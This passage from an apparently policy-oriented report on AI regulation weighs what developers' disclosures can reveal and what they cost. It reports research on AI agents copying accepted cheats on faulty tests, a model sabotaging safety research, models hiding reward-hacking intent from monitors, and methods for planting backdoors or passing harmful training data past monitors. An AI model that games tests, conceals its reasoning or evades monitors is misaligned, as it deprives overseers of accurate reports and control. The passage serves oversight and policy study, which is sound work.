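| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% of attempts |
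| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and internal activity | From 7 points better to 4 points worse than conversation only, depending on how the model was trained |
| Taylor and colleagues | Conversation and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, then further training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
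| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an automated agent; faults not concealed | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

The rows cannot be compared directly, because the faults differ in difficulty and the experiments define success differently. Within each experiment, more access usually helped, but by less than the four-team game had suggested.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

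Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training for one narrow purpose changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out the strategy for itself might leave evidence in its written reasoning. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a regulator can't correct the success rates for the difference between planted and natural faults.

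Some faults fall between the two kinds. When Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, the model became misaligned much more broadly. Owain Evans, who studies such effects, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model tried to sabotage a real safety research project. The researchers had set up the cheating but not the sabotage. Models like this could be a better test for auditors than one with a planted liking for chocolate.

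A little evidence also comes from faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several odd behaviours that the company later described in the Claude 4 system card. But Anthropic had complete access to Claude Mythos 5 and still missed its recklessness before release, so access to weights and training data doesn't make up for leaving out the right kind of test.

### What training data can predict

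A short summary of training data, such as the European documentation form requires, can leave out what most affects a model's behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found this effect under a wide range of conditions and identified features of a model's internal activity that correspond to a "misaligned persona". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes these features as predicting and controlling the effect.

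Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea in *Persona Vectors* to predict a change of character before any training takes place. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. For each of the $n$ prompts $x_i$ in a training set, the researchers compare the response in the data, $y_i$, with the response $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway:

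$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big)\cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the model's average internal activity over a response and $v$ is the persona vector. If $\Delta$ is large, the data pull the model towards the trait. The measure predicted fairly well how much each trait would increase after training, and it picked out some harmful examples that an AI reader had passed. But the measure requires both the data and the weights, so a regulator could not calculate it from a written summary.

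*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries an approach that needs fewer resources. A language model reads a description of the data and a small random sample, then rates how strongly the data show the known causes of emergent misalignment. The sample could miss important examples, because a few can matter far more than the rest. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A filing that disclosed only the percentage of bad data would be the same in both cases.

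Samples are even less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. If those 250 were among a billion documents, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 0.25% chance of seeing any of them.

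Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a study in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic corrupted 0.1% of the text used in pre-training. After clean post-training, the largest model still produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. A test counted as a success if any of 32 responses contained the command, so if every response had the same independent chance of containing it, that chance would be about 8%. This is still far too high for an agent that can run commands on a company's computers, and tests without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor.

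### Data that pass inspection

An inspector who read all the training data could still miss harmful data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can be transmitted in the same way, even when the text contains nothing a reader would object to.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data meant to make a small research model misaligned without setting off a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses on its own data. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by placing the bad conduct in fiction and role-play. This shows that a developer could truthfully report that all its data had passed screening and still have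 a misaligned model. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful data get through by accident, because the researchers describe the setup as deliberately one-sided and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless data to a training set can create a backdoor, which is a problem for any inspection that takes one dataset at a time. They instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, from prompts with other names or none, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and in English to all others.

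Their explanation is that in the first dataset the task and the name always occur together. Training then attributes the German to the task, which a later conversation doesn't involve, so nothing shows. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple statistical model, the share of the trait that appears when somebody uses the trigger is

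$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 76%, while any number of unrelated ones leaves the figure at 3%.

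Misalignment followed a similar pattern, but the effect was smaller. The researchers trained a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead the model's own normal answers under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under the normal instruction, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem.

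The persona measure would probably have missed this too, because the difference it calculates is close to zero for answers the model wrote itself. Adding those answers would have cut the average to about a fifth of its value and made the dataset look safer. That forecast would have been fair for ordinary prompts but poor for prompts with the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small models and purpose-built data, and have not tested pre-training or full training of large models. Even so, a list of datasets with a clean result for each is weaker evidence than it looks. A regulator would also need to know how the developer combined the datasets, and whether one has a feature, such as a fixed template, that the others lack.

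### Faults that appear only in groups

All these auditors examined one model at a time. That can miss how strongly agents can influence one another, as Vaid (2026) shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they could instead submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted.

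A regulator couldn't have allowed for this by adding a fixed margin to the single-agent results, because models differed in how far they followed others:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

After a single example, gpt-4.1 cheated much more than gpt-5.6-terra, even though it looks like the safest of the three in the first column. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

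Even a low rate of cheating per agent can make cheating likely somewhere in a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating first, the chance that at least one does is about 69%, and if the system accepts that cheat, most of the others may follow. However, the starting rate depends heavily on the set-up. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told this. In another experiment, agents in teams of up to 256 hardly cheated while the record was empty.

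An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the results in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating more, especially when it came before the system had accepted any cheats. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat, among agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that one agent found a way to fool the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the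 fraudulent ones. To foresee this, an official would have needed to know how much of each other's work the agents could read and what determined which work they saw.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

Auditors of agents rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what frontier models do. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. Since written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, he tested this explanation by showing agents the same cheat and changing only the label. They copied it far more often when the label was "accepted", and copying fell from 96% to 68% when he added a line saying the acceptance had been withdrawn after an audit. An auditor can run this kind of experiment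 on a model whose reasoning is incomplete or hidden, provided the auditor can control what the model sees.

Auditors can read a model's internal activity instead, but this is less certain. Vaid measured how closely the activity in a small open-weight model resembled that of a model with permission to cheat, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, but the confidence intervals overlap.

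The developer's training methods also affect how much a regulator can infer from reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour. Vaid recounts work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. To tell this model from an honest one, a regulator needs to know whether the developer trained it against the monitor, as well as what the monitor found.

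## What each kind of disclosure costs

This information takes time and money for developers to produce and for regulators to read. Few organisations have published cost estimates, and most of those organisations had an interest in the figure being high or low.

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended stricter rules for general-purpose models, so it had a reason to show that compliance would be cheap. But some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, raise the estimate. The analysis covers the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act, not the final law, and counts only work developers weren't already doing.

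| Computation used in training | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total as a share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The total cost rises by only about 70% when the computation rises a hundredfold. Much of the cost is therefore fixed, so it burdens small developers most. A company that invested €5 million in a model would have to spend roughly a sixth more to meet the duties in the first row.

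### Describing the model and its training data

About €330,000 of the €360,000 pays for a quality management system, the standing procedures a company uses to check its own compliance. The technical documentation costs only €20,000 to €30,000, according to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which concerned high-risk systems. The Commission may have leaned towards a low figure because it had proposed the law. But its later Model Documentation Form asks mostly for short answers, so filling it in need not cost more.

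Companies also have to answer questions about what they submit. The AI Office called its first formal request a "simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, thinks it was more complicated.

The Future Society gives no separate cost figure for documenting training data. The cost probably depends on when a developer does the work. Engineers who record each dataset's source, cleaning and known faults as they add it can summarise those records quickly, while reconstructing the same history after training could take far longer.

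Start-ups object most strongly to paperwork. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the burden on smaller companies disproportionate, and the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) makes a similar complaint. Their best argument is that a small firm must pay nearly as much as a large one. The German association also cites the Commission's expectation that simplifying the rules will save up to €5 billion by 2029. That is weaker evidence, because the figure covers a whole package of digital measures, including ones on data and privacy law (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025).

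Eunews (2025) reports that lighter AI Act documentation alone is expected to save at least €225 million a year. The Commission produced this figure while promoting its own proposals, and such figures can depend heavily on assumptions. For example, a Commission staff document published by the Council of the EU calculates one saving under the data rules by multiplying a €500 fee by 38,000 companies, assuming each company makes between a quarter of an application and one application a year. The result ranges from €5 million to €19 million.

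The costliest duties start at 10^25 operations, a scale few small firms reach. Small firms also read these documents. A start-up that builds on someone else's model needs to know how the developer tested it, and has to run the tests itself if the developer doesn't say.

### Running tests

An automated test can be very cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, reports a cost of $50 to $500 per model for about 1,000 runs. These figures may be too low, since the paper's prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) puts the cost of one run of the hardest part of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, at $1,265 for GPT-4.5 and $9 for DeepSeek-R1. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for one model on a programming test. The paper proposes a way to cut such costs,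 which is a reason to emphasise them, but the figure is broadly in line with the others.

Serious attempts to break a model's safeguards cost much more. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took over 700,000 hours of computing. At an illustrative $2 per hour, that would have cost $1.4 million. Staff time is also expensive. The Future Society's €362,500 for internal tests pays for five staff for three months.

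Most of the cost of disclosing test results comes from testing the model, which the leading developers do anyway. A developer that has already run a test knows the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring method, and could add them to a system card in an afternoon.

### Hosting outside evaluators

The Future Society estimates that outside evaluation costs €101,162 to €410,201. It based this range on interviews and on prices in other regulated industries, because non-profits and academics were doing most of the evaluation work for less than its market price. As an example of the time involved, METR reports that it took eleven weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

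Developers must also assign staff to supervise visiting evaluators, set up secure access and answer questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe these demands in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* but don't estimate what they would cost. They work mainly at research organisations that study AI risk, and they favour more access. They argue that the benefits may outweigh the burdens, since companies often invite evaluators without being legally required to. However, companies choose the terms of those visits, so their willingness is weak evidence of how burdensome deeper, compulsory access would be.

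The largest cost may be delay. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, holding it back for two weeks would postpone or lose about $50 million in revenue, roughly a hundred times the highest estimate for the evaluation itself. This helps explain why evaluators get so little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

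Evaluators could avoid much of the delay by starting earlier and working alongside the developer's own testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreeing in advance which systems, documents and staff evaluators can access. Such an agreement prevents a developer from restricting access once the findings look bad. But nobody can foresee everything an evaluator will need, and later requests may hold up the review.

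### Forecasts, near misses and updates

Deployment simulation would cost roughly $39,000 per million conversations at the prices *Risky-Bench* lists for Claude Haiku 4.5, which are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. This estimate assumes that the new model reads 3,000 tokens of each old conversation and writes 1,000, and that a grader then reads all 4,000 and writes 200. Measuring the real rate of misbehaviour after release needs only the grader, which would cost about $15,000 per million conversations. A leading model would cost more per token, and the staff who build and check the simulation probably cost more than the computing.

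Simulating agents is more expensive. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra included 54,218 coding tasks. At $1.53 each, the average cost of an attempt at the CyberGym benchmark, they would have cost about $83,000 in total.

Finding near misses is the main cost of disclosing them. Anthropic's search for further incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. People spending five minutes on each would need about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. An AI reviewer that read 10,000 tokens of each transcript at $3 per million could do it for about $276,000. A leading developer can afford that, but an AI reviewer can miss incidents, and people still have to investigate whatever it finds.

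The cost of reporting a change after release depends almost entirely on what must be sent with the report. Sending a regulator the new wording of a system prompt costs next to nothing. Repeating a $2,200 test after each of 50 edits would cost $110,000, and repeating a full set of 20 such tests each time would cost $2.2 million. Requiring a week with outside evaluators for every edit would make frequent updates impossible, including urgent repairs. European policy has moved towards lighter duties in this area. The European Commission's list of simplifications includes ending the prescribed format for plans to monitor products after sale.

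### Secrets, privacy and security

Some costs would remain even if the paperwork were free:

| Disclosure | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's design and training | Competitors could copy methods that took years to develop |
| Training data | Competitors could seek out the same sources, and copyright owners could sue |
| Test results and safeguards | Attackers could learn which kinds of request get through |
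| Access for outside evaluators | An evaluator could leak secrets or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Forecasts based on real use | Readers could see private conversations if the developer shared examples |
| Near misses | Claimants could use them in court, and attackers could copy the technique |
| Changes after release | Attackers could concentrate on whatever the developer had just altered |

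The developers' best argument against disclosure is that some safety information is itself dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several of them, takes a moderate form of this view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which calls for useful information to reach the right people in time.

The usual reply is to give different readers different information. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, other developers would learn how a model had misbehaved in an incident, but not its architecture, training methods or data. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, and a company might send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some departments. This answers most of the objection about competitors. The security objection is harder to answer because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, criminals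 could intercept a report or an authorised reader could misuse it. A regulator that received the details Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would have to guard them as securely as Anthropic does.

Giving evaluators access to a model raises similar problems. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a model's probabilities for each possible next word can reveal its size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They propose three levels of access. Ordinary conversation with the model might be enough for a minor update, partial access to its internal workings for a large gain in ability, and full access, including further training, for a fundamental one.

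*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) matches the precautions to the sensitivity of the information. Staff could read organisation charts on the company's normal systems, but would study technical secrets in a secure room, for a limited time and with monitoring. OpenAI has already used one of these precautions when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models at a limited rate, so nobody could copy it in bulk.

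Privacy matters most for records of real use. OpenAI replays conversations only from users who have allowed it to learn from them, but an investigator may need records from people who gave no such permission. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, which would help investigators but could require developers to store private conversations for longer. The privacy objection is weakest for internal tests, where the Hugging Face incident began, because they usually involve no members of the public.

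### Why looking harder can look worse

Suppose two developers each have 100 near misses in a year. One searches its logs carefully and finds 80, while the other barely looks and finds 10. If both report everything they find, the careful developer appears eight times as dangerous.

Reporting can also bring bad publicity, lawsuits and fines. A developer gains from a search only if

$$B > S + D$$

where $B$ is the value to the company of finding and fixing the fault, $S$ is the cost of the search and $D$ is the cost of disclosing what it finds. If the fix is worth $200,000 and the search costs $50,000, the company should search. If disclosure would cost another $300,000, the company is better off not knowing. Kolt and colleagues make the same point about testing, since a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from running rigorous ones.

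Penalties for concealment help only a little. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. If officials had a 5% chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the same 5% chance of discovery would make the expected penalty at most $30 million. But even the European penalty has little effect on a company that never searched its logs, because it has no findings to conceal.

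A regulator could correct for differences in how carefully developers search their logs by having someone plant 50 harmless imitation incidents in each developer's logs and counting how many the developer finds. Suppose a careful developer reports 80 real incidents and finds 40 of the imitations. It detects 80% of incidents, which implies a true total of about 100. If a careless developer reports ten real incidents and finds five of the imitations, its true total is also about 100. This method assumes that imitations are as hard to find as real incidents, which may not be true, but it would reward developers for searching.

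Safe harbours make disclosure less risky for a company by protecting it from legal consequences for what it reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying those in environmental and financial regulation, and GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. A broad safe harbour could be abused, because a negligent company might report an incident mainly to escape the consequences, leaving its victims without compensation. This objection hardly applies to near misses, since they have no victims.

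Confidential channels limit the damage to a company's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that incident reports under New York's law are exempt from public-records requests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies with an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Companies might prefer to receive such warnings without contributing any, so Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute. They might also require a deposit that companies get back if they take part in good faith.

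Safety researchers want these protections to come with a wider duty to report. GovAI recommends that the law cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious. Its best argument is that, although several jurisdictions already required incident reports, the public learned of the recent incidents only through outside research and voluntary announcements. The objection is that a wide duty would produce huge numbers of trivial reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses how to combine compulsory reporting above a threshold with voluntary reporting below it.

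Late changes to California's SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. This may help explain why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold.

The same changes made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. In a letter published by Encode (2025), civil-society groups had supported an earlier version that would have required developers to publish them. Publication would let journalists, researchers and rival companies notice what an official overlooks, but companies write less openly for the public, as Anthropic did in its risk report of August 2026. If the assessments stay confidential, officials have to be able to understand them without outside help.

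### Who reads the reports

The earlier version of SB 53 gave the regulator's work to California's Department of Justice, which expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). The department was asking for the money, so it had little reason to underestimate the cost. Even so, $2 million is 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue at which a single company becomes subject to the law's heavier duties.

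The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter in which eight think tanks ask for 160 by 2030, and predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until then. New York's oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office will receive incident reports, and a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risk from each large developer. The state's attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

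Hiring more people doesn't guarantee expertise. California's estimate works out at about $250,000 per post, including the consultants, whereas The Future Society's 2023 calculation used a salary of about €425,000 from an Anthropic advertisement for a cybersecurity researcher. Regulators could share information and scarce experts instead of each hiring their own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

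Reading transcripts takes time even for experts. If the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had split their roughly 1,300 transcripts between them and read for eight hours a day during their six days at OpenAI, they would have had under seven minutes for each. They largely relied on AI agents instead, and a regulator that did the same would have to check the agents' conclusions.

Officials can also miss a warning in a long document, even if the document leaves nothing out. Suppose a report contains 200 findings, one of them serious, and officials have time to investigate five. If they have to choose at random, they have a 2.5% chance of picking the serious one. If the developer has to list its 20 most worrying findings first and includes the serious one, choosing from that list raises the chance to 25%.

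Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, also conclude that too much detail can overwhelm readers, while too little may omit what matters. Writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that supports documentation, they reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 studies of their effects, and found mixed evidence that documentation improves how organisations manage AI. Separate documents for engineers, officials and the public would suit each group better, but companies would find them harder to keep up to date.

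A short list of the most worrying findings would take less work than several complete documents, but the developer would choose what went on it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the cyber test continue after the June alert, so they might well have left the alert off such a list. Officials would still need the full record and enough time to look through parts the developer had not pointed out.
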